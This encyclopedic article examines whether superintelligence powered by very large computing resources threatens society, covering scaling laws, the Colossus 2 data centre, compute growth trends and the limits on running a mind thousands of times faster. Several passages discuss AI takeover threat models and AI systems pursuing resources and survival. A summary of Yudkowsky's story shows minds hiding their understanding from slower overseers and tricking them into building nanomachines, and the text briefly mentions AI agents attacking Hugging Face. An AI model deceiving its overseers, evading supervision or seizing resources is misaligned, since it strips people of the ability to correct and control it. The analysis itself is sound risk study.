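# Superintelligence backed by very large computing power as a threat to society

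## The argument that more computing power makes AI more dangerous

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than the best human minds, or than large groups of experts, in nearly all cognitive work. One argument holds that an AI becomes dangerous to society when very large computing resources let it think faster, run in many copies, search longer for answers and help build its own successors. Much of the discussion goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The most detailed recent treatment of the technical side is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. It examines how AI might develop from human level to artificial superintelligence (ASI) and what might stop it.

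### Terms

Compute, the computing power that goes into AI, covers the chips, the electricity that runs them and the number of operations they perform. A data centre that answers millions of questions at once uses far more of it than a phone that sorts photographs by face. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5. Engineers measure the compute used to build a model in total FLOP and a machine's speed in FLOP per second. Developers use training compute once, to build a model, and inference compute each time somebody runs the finished model.

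A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Dishwasher", for example, might become "dish" and "washer". An instance is one running copy of a model, so two neighbours using the same chatbot at the same moment are using two instances. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent that books a holiday, for example, looks up trains, compares hotels and fills in the forms.

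Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a typical human on most cognitive tasks. Definitions of superintelligence vary. Bostrom's 1997 definition, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala reproduce in the wiki entry *Superintelligence*, is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it needs perhaps a tenth of the time. They also count a collective of millions of instances as one superintelligence, so a company could in principle meet their definition by adding copies, even if no single copy were smarter than a person.

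### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. An AI is software. Whoever holds the files can copy them and run them on any sufficiently powerful computer.
2. More compute makes an AI more capable, through several channels: higher speed, more instances, longer search, larger memory, and a greater contribution to the making of better AI.
3. The world's supply of compute is growing, and a few companies or governments can gather a large share of it.
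4. A very capable AI, or whoever directs it, may act against the interests of society.
5. Legislatures, courts, regulators and the public respond at human speed, so the harm may arrive before the response.

If all five hold, more compute in the wrong circumstances means more danger, but some are better supported than others. There is little dispute that people can copy an AI, since they can copy any software. The growth of compute can be measured, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Growth alone does not concentrate compute among a few owners, however. They expect falling costs to make today's best capabilities cheap and widely available, which would spread some of the power even if a few owners kept the newest systems.

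Some evidence suggests that institutions respond slowly. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that surveillance technology had changed greatly over several decades while regulation was slow to respond. But privacy erodes gradually, so his example is weak evidence about a crisis that lasts hours. The supervision of AI is a closer parallel. Genewein and colleagues point out that human feedback is slow and expensive, which pushes developers to let AI systems work with fewer checks. They add that large groups of fast agents would produce more material than people could read. They also list deliberate slowdown among the things that might hold AI back. A government that sets limits in advance does not have to react as fast as a machine.

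The two weakest links are the steps from compute to intelligence and from ability to harm. Counting chips settles neither of them.

### Advantages of digital systems

The case that compute makes AI more capable begins with six advantages that Genewein and colleagues say digital intelligence has over biological intelligence. They expect all six to grow with faster or more plentiful hardware.

| Advantage | Why it grows with compute | Why a brain cannot match it |
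|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | More chips process more tokens in the same second; current models already take in several books in seconds. | Eyes, ears, hands and mouth set the pace at which a person reads, listens, writes and speaks. |
| Internal processing speed | Faster chips finish each step of reasoning sooner, and additional chips follow more lines of reasoning side by side. | Neurons signal at rates that biology fixes. |
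| Working memory and memorisation | Larger and faster memory lets a system keep more material in view and retain more of what it has read. | The skull leaves no room for extra tissue. |
| Moving between machines | Every more powerful computer that someone builds is a possible new home for an existing AI. | A mind cannot leave the brain in which it developed. |
| Lossless copying | Each additional block of chips can host another instance, complete with the memories of the original. | Nobody can duplicate an expert, and educating a new one takes years. |
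| Shared learning | More chips run more instances, which gather more experience, and can then train on the pooled record. | People have to put what they have learned into words, and lose much of it on the way. |

Software can ordinarily be copied and moved, but sharing what it learns is less simple. Identical instances can exchange the numerical adjustments that training produces, which people cannot do, but a record of what another agent saw and did may not be enough to teach good decisions. Extra hardware also does not speed up every task equally. Adding chips lets a system work on more things at once, but a long chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, needs faster chips. Moving data between thousands of chips also takes time and can leave some of them idle.

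The list also measures resources, and a system can have these and still think poorly. Genewein and colleagues report Neil Lawrence's argument that humans are forced to form deep models of the world and a hierarchy of abstractions because they communicate through a narrow channel. A machine that can exchange everything in full may have less need of abstractions and may never form them. Models trained on human writing do seem to handle human abstractions, though it is unclear whether that is enough to answer Lawrence.

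### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans do work that no other animal can. It need not be faster than people at the things they already do.

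If somebody already has human-level software, hardware alone could make it faster. For a collective superintelligence, hardware supplies the members, but someone still has to organise them. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find the answer in a tenth of the time, while ten people working side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Adding people helps when a task splits into parts, but coordinating those parts requires communication, which adds overhead. Organisations can also be slower than their members. For example, a shop assistant can stop a thief at once, but the company may have needed months to work out the procedures that put the assistant there.

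Quality is the one form of superintelligence that hardware alone cannot supply. Someone who does not follow a proof may still not follow it after reading it faster or working through it with a thousand copies of themselves. Developers can use more chips to train a better model, but they also need suitable data and algorithms. Bostrom allows that any form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, though each is best at different tasks, so a fast or numerous population of ordinary minds might in the end design a mind of higher quality. This assumes that enough time and enough minds can solve the problem of designing better ones, which is much of what the sceptics doubt.

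### From compute to intelligence

In theory, enough compute is sufficient for superintelligence. Prediction is a search through hypotheses about the world and planning is a search through possible courses of action, so a larger search should give better results. Genewein and colleagues connect this idea to AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that earns the highest expected reward on average over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Programs can approximate it and improve with more compute, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for each equal gain in intelligence. Strong chess programs also search, but they examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games and owe their strength largely to good estimates of which lines are worth following.

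For the models that companies build today there is better evidence, in the form of scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's performance to its size, its data and its training compute. Many are approximately power laws. In the simplest form the model's error *E* depends on training compute *C* as

*E* = *k* · *C*^(−α),

where *k* and α are constants. To halve the error a developer must multiply *C* by 2^(1/α). If α were 0.1, the factor would be 2^10, or roughly a thousand. Such laws have predicted the performance of larger models well, and have sometimes failed. They make progress foreseeable and expensive, and they leave open how much a given fall in error is worth in practical ability. If each equal gain in ability takes a constant multiple of effective compute, then even exponential growth in compute yields only steady, linear progress. If ability grows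 in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues regard both outcomes, and anything between them, as possible.

They also doubt that inference compute is enough on its own, because they judge that a present-day model given more and more of it plateaus fairly soon. Their case for reaching superintelligence through quantity alone relies on running many copies. If individual systems stalled near human level while compute kept growing, its owners could run millions or billions of instances, each much faster than a person. In their view, it is hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence. The argument is persuasive for work that divides easily but conjectural for other work, because nobody yet knows how the ability of a group of AI systems grows with its size. It also assumes that AGI has already arrived.

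Older doubts appear in Brundage (2015), *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested there that AI might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, as might human intelligence, and observed that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between a technology's funding and its later rate of progress. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so it can't be improved in just one place, and no single project is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. These remarks predate large language models, which have improved with scale. Their improvement is evidence against an early wall, but AI could still hit one later. It does less to weaken Hanson's argument, which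 is about who would get ahead. Several rivals with powerful AI may still be dangerous, but not in the same way as one machine or one owner with no equal.

### From ability to harm

An AI able to do great damage would not necessarily do any. The argument that it might usually relies on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for small exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

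He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis depends largely on this definition, because skill at finding means is useful whatever the end. AIXI is an example, since its mathematics accepts any computable reward. *arguing orthogonality published form*, the abstract of a paper on a narrower version of the thesis, argues in three steps that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and physically; that people who can build human-level AI can build it with a very wide range of goals; and that the same holds for any superintelligence people could build, directly or through other machines.

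The opposing view is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to behave well, because there are moral truths, a good enough mind would discover them, and nobody can fully understand such a truth without some motivation to act on it. If so, the large part of Bostrom's graph that combines high intelligence with monstrous aims would be empty. One reply comes from David Hume, who held that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view. He answers that even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be superb at planning without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also have a constitution so alien that it contains nothing like human beliefs and desires.

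The disagreement depends on whether moral understanding is part of the skill that makes an agent powerful. A swindler often knows exactly what the victim would consider wrong and uses that knowledge. This suggests that an agent can predict moral judgements without sharing them, though someone who believes that moral truths are self-motivating would reply that the swindler has not fully understood them. Bostrom has the stronger argument about danger, because an agent without this fuller understanding could still plan well enough to do harm.

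The thesis implies only that a superintelligence with bad aims is possible, and by the same reasoning one with good aims is possible too. To get from possibility to risk, Bostrom adds that simple goals would be easier to build in than human-like values, and that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, including survival and acquiring resources. Those resources include computing hardware, so an AI might seek more compute as well as run on it. Genewein and colleagues note that theoretical designs exist for agents that accept correction or are indifferent to interruption, but that turning these into guarantees for the largest systems remains unsolved. Systems that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own might avoid part of the difficulty, although there is strong economic pressure to build agents that act with little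 supervision.

None of this is necessary if a person gives the AI a bad aim. An AI that faithfully serves its owner is as dangerous as the owner's intentions and its own abilities make it. This half of the premise therefore holds whatever is true about moral motivation.

### The ten cases

This section uses Colossus 2, a supercomputer for AI, to examine whether computing power is growing and becoming concentrated among a few owners. It then uses two thought experiments, a human-level mind that runs thousands of times faster and a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", to consider how much speed alone and the number of minds alone matter. The measured results that follow include a simulated network attack with increasing token budgets, which shows whether more inference compute makes AI more likely to succeed at a harmful task, and mathematical proofs, which show what that compute can achieve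 when others can check the answer. AI research by AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI is used to test whether compute can speed up the development of better AI, the mechanism behind the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965.

The remaining cases concern society more directly. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a real event that tests the argument's step from ability to harm. Scenarios in which AI systems take over are about how much harm could follow if the systems pursued their own aims, while scenarios in which the people who control the computers seize power are about the harm that could follow from human aims. Legal thresholds and proposed limits on computing power test whether governments can prevent harm by controlling compute.

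## Colossus 2 and the growth of AI supercomputers

Colossus 2 is an AI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, started clearing land for it in February 2025, and about sixteen months later it had more computing capacity than any other known site. It is a test case for the third premise, that the supply of compute is growing and a few owners can gather a large share of it.

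### Chips, network and power

The research organisation Epoch AI gives the fullest public account of the site in *Colossus 2*, which estimates its size from satellite images, company filings and visible cooling equipment. The first 110,000 processors, Nvidia GB200s, were running by October 2025. Another 110,000, of the newer GB300 type, followed by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more by mid-June. Epoch compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, and each chip at Colossus 2 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. In August 2026 the site had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and had cost an estimated $35.8 billion. *Colossus 1*, Epoch's profile of the older site nearby, puts that site at 276,000 H100-equivalents and its cost at $12.9 billion.

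A large model does not fit on one chip, so training divides the model or the data among many chips, which need a fast network to exchange results repeatedly. Nvidia reports that the network at Colossus 1 sustained 95% data throughput across 100,000 chips. According to Heffernan's *SpaceX*, one new building at Colossus 2 will have 220,000 GB300s with 800-gigabit network cards. PYMNTS's *SpaceX IPO Filing Ties 93% of $28.5 Trillion Market to AI* reports that SpaceX claims to have built the "world's largest coherent supercomputer". Nobody outside the company has confirmed that the whole site can work as one machine, and Epoch AI warns that a single data centre may not serve as one training cluster even if all its servers share a network. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use Colossus 2, so SpaceX does not have all of it for its own models.

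Whether Colossus 2 is still the largest AI data center depends on the date and the measure. In September 2026 it led with about 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electrical capacity for computing hardware, excluding cooling. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked it second, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put it first again. This 20% lead is smaller than the uncertainty, since Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 has a clearer lead in computing capacity, with 1.48 million H100-equivalents against 1.02 million for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses.

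Musk's own figures are higher than Epoch's. Heffernan quotes him as saying on 25 September that 550,000 chips were running at Colossus 2, with 220,000 to follow within a week and another 220,000 in November. That would make 990,000, while Epoch's estimate for the end of November corresponds to only about 580,000. The two figures may cover different buildings, and some chips may have been installed without power. One reason to treat Musk's figures with caution is that when he announced a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) in January, satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 MW, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*.

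The site grew faster than its connection to the electricity grid. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI bought a former power plant six miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for a year without a permit. Cleanview, which tracks such projects, found that Colossus 2 had about 550,000 chips while still receiving no utility power. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional utility, has since connected it. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) reports Musk's claim that the connection will add almost a gigawatt, a figure the utility did not confirm.

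### How fast compute is growing

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Its trends are based on the systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Their performance grew 2.5 times a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6 times. Power needs doubled every year and hardware costs rose 1.9 times. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at a US government laboratory, which needed 13 MW. By March 2025 it was Colossus 1, which had over 50 times the performance and needed about 300 MW. If the record had grown 2.5 times a year from then on, it would have reached about 950,000 H100-equivalents in late November 2026, so Colossus 2 is well ahead of the trend.

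Epoch AI's newer figures give different doubling times because they measure different things. One follows the largest single site. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises another, which adds up the AI chips that all manufacturers have sold. *AI data centers* gives a third, for the power capacity of the largest site.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
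|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 9 months | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Power that those machines need | 2.0× | 12 months | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 3.3× | 7 months | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of the largest site | 2.3× | 10 months | since mid-2024 | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity of all AI chips worldwide | 3.3× | 7 months | since 2022 | *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* |
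| Compute in the largest training runs | 4.2× | 6 months | 2018–2024 | Sevilla and Roldán, cited by Pilz and colleagues |

Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Training compute grows faster still, partly because developers lengthen their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 each year. They cannot do this for long, because a three-month run that lengthened at this rate would take about seven years a decade later. The trend for the largest site is uncertain because it rests on ten observations. When Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, most results showed growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

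The evidence that AI computing power is becoming more concentrated is mixed. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, and that the United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. Their data covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but they consider the shift from governments and universities to companies robust. No single company has stayed ahead, though, and Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each had the largest site at some point since August 2024. The largest site has grown at about the same rate as the world's stock of chips, so its share has not clearly increased. Epoch estimates that chips sold through 2025 amount to 20.2 million H100-equivalents. If that stock kept growing 3.3 times a year, Colossus 2 had roughly 2.5% of the total in late November 2026.

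AI companies sometimes use data centres they do not own. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 and also uses New Carlisle, so ownership figures do not show how much compute it can direct. Chip supply is more concentrated than data centre ownership, since Nvidia's products make up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity.

### How training compute becomes capability

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a passage of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the real one more probable. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes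 about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. All of Colossus 2, running at 40% of peak speed, the efficiency that Pilz and colleagues assume, would finish this in about an hour and a half. A ninety-day run could use about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, some 1,500 times as much.

Scaling laws describe what the extra operations buy. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and co-authors fitted the power law from the previous section, *E* = *k* · *C*^(−α), to language models and found an exponent α of about 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the error by

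10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89,

a fall of about 11%. A thousand times the compute lowers it by about 29%, and to halve it a developer would need 2^20, or about a million, times as much.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. Their formula also includes a minimum error, because no model can predict human writing perfectly. Genewein and colleagues add that curves relating compute to test results typically steepen and later level off. Developers now also use compute for training by trial and error and for longer reasoning, neither of which Kaplan's formula covers.

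Even with an accurate forecast of the error, developers would not know which abilities a model will have. The error is an average over all kinds of text, and much of it comes from ordinary words, so a model could become much better at chemistry with hardly any effect on the average. Many tasks also require a series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a task of twenty independent steps only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability, and a developer who tracks only the average error may not expect it.

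### Ten years of effective compute growth

Genewein and colleagues reach their estimate of effective compute growth by multiplying three factors. Compute per dollar improves about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10. Ten such years would multiply effective compute by 10^10, or ten billion. Put into Kaplan's formula, even this would lower the prediction error by only about 68%, though nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that far. It could also pay for more running copies of today's models than there are people.

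The hardware factor of 1.5 a year may be slightly high. Tech Jack Solutions reports an Epoch estimate that performance per dollar improves by 37% a year, which compounds to a factor of 23 over a decade, compared with 58 at 1.5 a year. The first two factors together imply that physical compute grows by a factor of 3.75 a year, somewhat more than the 3.3 that Epoch measured for the world's chips. But multiplying 3.3 by the third factor, 3, gives 9.9, so the rounded estimate of ten describes recent growth well.

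The yearly factor for algorithms is harder to check. Researchers choose a past result, such as the score of a well-known 2012 image-recognition program, and measure how much less compute a newer method needs to match it. This gave a factor of about 3 for image recognition and similar or higher factors for language. A more recent estimate for modern models is about 6, which would make effective compute grow about twentyfold a year. But a method that matches an old result with less compute does not necessarily help as much at the frontier, so the measured savings may overstate how much algorithms improve the newest models.

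Growth in spending is the factor least likely to last. Epoch finds that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026. If it grew 2.5 times a year, it would exceed the country's entire output in less than five years. Sustaining that rate for a decade would require an economy transformed by AI, so a forecast that relies on it assumes much of what it is meant to prove. If spending stopped growing after five years but the other two factors kept improving, effective compute would still rise about 330 million times over the decade, compared with 32 billion times, on the unrounded figures, if all three continued. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of a fixed AI task fell by three-quarters each year, a billion-dollar task would cost about a quarter of a million dollars after six years and just under $1,000 after ten.

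### Limits on growth

Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the main constraint. If the trends they identified continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will use two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, which is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies could avoid needing such a large site by spreading a training run across several locations. SpaceX has raised its target to about 13 GW in 2027 across all its sites. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) consider this possible but found only 3.6 GW under construction.

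A shortage of memory could slow growth even where there is enough power. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* mentions shortages of both processors and memory. More money cannot fix these shortages quickly, because new chip factories take years to build.

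Capital is a less immediate limit. Epoch projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow more or draw on reserves. Epoch nevertheless concluded in its study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the next obstacle. Income from renting out computing sites helps to explain why. Heffernan reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1. At that rate, the rent would cover Epoch's estimate of the site's capital cost in under a year, excluding running costs. If demand for AI fell, such contracts would be harder to renew and new sites harder to finance.

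Projects also run late. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Meta's Prometheus site would reach a million H100-equivalents by October and that a site in Cedar Rapids would have nearly as many by mid-November. At the end of November Prometheus had 770,000, and Cedar Rapids was not among the five largest sites. Revised estimates may explain some of the gap. Epoch includes a planned site only once construction has started and completion seems likely, so its projections already leave out many announced sites that may never be built.

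Local opposition has delayed SpaceX and cost it money, but has not stopped it. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) describes fights over permits and pollution from dozens of temporary turbines. The civil rights organisation NAACP has sued, and The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency found xAI had run turbines in violation of federal law. The company has agreed to remove 69 turbines, according to Skidmore, but Mississippi upheld its permit for 41 others with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. ServerNews reports that the state also sought about $6.1 million in fines for construction that began too early. That is less than 0.02% of what Colossus 2 had cost by August. A court order to switch off the turbines would matter far more, and SpaceX has warned investors that injunctions or lost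 permits could harm its AI business.

Training data may run short even if the supercomputers are built on time. Under Hoffmann's rule, if training compute grew fourfold each year for ten years, developers would need about a thousand times as much text, which is more than people will write. Genewein and colleagues think developers may make up the shortfall with data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. This should work best where a program can check the result, as with computer code that can be tested. It is less clear how to produce reliable new data about politics or business strategy, where the effects of a bad decision may take years to appear.

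## A human-level mind run thousands of times faster

A speed superintelligence thinks faster than a person but no better, so any new danger would come from the hardware alone. Nobody has built one, but several writers have described what it might do.

### Three versions of the thought experiment

Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence is a brain emulation, a simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original does. In the passage quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is roughly right. A year has 8,766 hours, so an eight-hour day would hold

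8 × 1,000,000 / 8,766 ≈ 913 years

of thought, without sleep or holidays. At a thousand times normal speed it would hold about eleven months.

To a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed, the outside world would seem almost still. A teacup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem like about 75 minutes, long enough to read a scientific paper. Bostrom uses the same example but overestimates the apparent fall at several hours.

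In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), people discover that their universe is a simulation run by much slower beings. The stars begin to flicker in a code that delivers one picture every ten years. Scientists study each picture for a decade and work out the physics of the outside world. They hide how much they have understood, get access to the aliens' internet and trick one alien into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for the people and three days for the aliens, a speed ratio of about 60 billion, and the aliens "never suspected a thing".

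The people stand for an AI and the aliens for its human overseers. But speed is only one of the people's advantages. Their average IQ is 140, one in a thousand is a potential Einstein, and their whole civilisation works on the problem. Yudkowsky also chose how careless to make the aliens. The story is more convincing about supervision, because the aliens see a few innocent-looking exchanges and none of the planning between those exchanges.

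Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, or ems, that typically run at about 1,000 times human speed. Hanson expects an em's cost to be proportional to its speed, so one em at a thousand times human speed would cost as much as a thousand at normal speed. In his scenario, managers run fast so they can coordinate more tasks, and ordinary humans live comfortably on the margins of em society.

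Fast ems also have to stay close together to talk without noticeable delays. People react in about a tenth of a second, so an em running a thousand times faster would notice a delay of a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip between speakers 15 kilometres apart, which is the limit Hanson gives. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 15 metres. Hanson expected ems to arrive before other kinds of AI were halfway to human ability. Language models have made that order unlikely, but the same delays would affect any fast mind.

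### Clock speed and thinking speed

The idea of a million-fold speed-up comes from comparing the brain with computer hardware. Bostrom's book compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a microprocessor that runs at 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 120 metres a second, while optical links between processors carry them at the speed of light. In a 2009 answer for Edge, an online science magazine, Bostrom wrote that an artificial neuron could run a million times faster than a biological one.

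These ratios compare individual components, but the speed of a thought also depends on how many components work at once and how many steps the thought takes. A brain has tens of billions of neurons working in parallel, and each combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, which is far more than a clock cycle does. When a language model produces 54 tokens a second, a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second goes through about 37 million cycles for each token, and a large model runs on many such chips.

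An emulation would have a similar problem, because its computer would need many cycles to update all the simulated neurons. Nobody knows how much detail the simulation would require. Ten million is therefore closer to an upper limit on the speed of an emulation on such chips than to an estimate of it.

### How fast today's models run

People speak at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240. If three words make four tokens, those rates are about 3.3 and 5.3 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 52, both at their strongest settings. *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*, also from Artificial Analysis, lists a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, at 104.

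Companies can also pay for faster service. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers selected customers a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that generates up to 750 tokens a second. This version runs on processors from Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. Cerebras claims in its announcement, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), that the extra speed does not reduce quality.

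| Activity | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|
| A person speaking | 3.3 | 1 |
| A person reading silently | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary service | 52 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary service | 54 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, ordinary service | 104 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (maximum) | 750 | 225 |

At 750 tokens a second, a model could write a 100,000-word book in about three minutes. But Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* points out that OpenAI's figures are maximums and OpenAI has not said how many requests reach them. The figures also exclude the time a model spends processing its input and waiting for tools and networks.

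Tokens per second also don't measure thinking directly. A model may write thousands of tokens about a puzzle that a person solves at a glance, or finish a program in a minute that would take a programmer all day. The table supports only the narrower conclusion that current models write tens to hundreds of times faster than people talk, far short of a million times faster.

### Why one instance cannot be sped up without limit

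A language model chooses each token based on all the tokens before it. As *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes, generating *n* tokens therefore takes *n* sequential steps, however much parallel hardware is available. Developers can partly avoid this by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check the guesses together, which saves time only when the guesses are right.

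Each step is slow mainly because of memory. To produce one token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so the highest possible speed for a single user is approximately

*T* = *B* / *S*,

where *B* is the memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second, and *S* is the size of the model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to show that a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, cannot exceed a few tens of tokens a second on any one chip with high-bandwidth memory. For example, a chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second could go through the model's 140 gigabytes about 29 times. Storing the parameters less precisely makes the model smaller and faster, but can also make it less accurate.

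Splitting the model among many chips lets them read its parts simultaneously, but they must then exchange results before any of them can continue. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip maker Nvidia, models this trade-off. One example is Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, running on 128 chips. Under the paper's assumptions, reading the parameters takes about 0.7 milliseconds per token and the exchanges take almost 0.6, which allows 776 tokens a second. Even infinitely fast memory would raise this only to about 1,800 unless the chips also communicated faster.

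Davies and colleagues conclude that new hardware could easily exceed 2,000 tokens a second for one user. Reaching 10,000 would take smaller models, shorter inputs or better algorithms. A speed of 10,000 tokens a second would be about 3,000 times that of human speech, so the thought experiment's "thousands of times faster" is just beyond what they expect from hardware alone. But their study covers models that work one token at a time, and a different kind of AI might not have the same limit.

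Serving one user quickly also means serving fewer people. Once a chip has read a parameter, it can use it for many users' tokens in almost no extra time. With a single user, most of its arithmetic units are idle. In an example from *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), a small model on an older Nvidia chip produces about 145 tokens a second for one user, although the chip's arithmetic units could handle roughly 10,000. Operators therefore group requests into batches, but larger batches make each user wait longer.

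Davies and colleagues calculate that, with short inputs, the 128 chips can give one user 776 tokens a second or about 12,000 users 28 each, a total of 337,000. Each token for the single user therefore uses over 400 times as much machine time. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the ratio falls to about 22, because the chips also have to store and read a separate record of each user's text. Either way, speed is more expensive than in Hanson's em economy, where a given amount of thought costs about the same at any speed. An owner who wants as much work as possible from a data centre would usually do better to run many slower instances and keep the fast ones for tasks that cannot be divided.

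### Oversight at human speed

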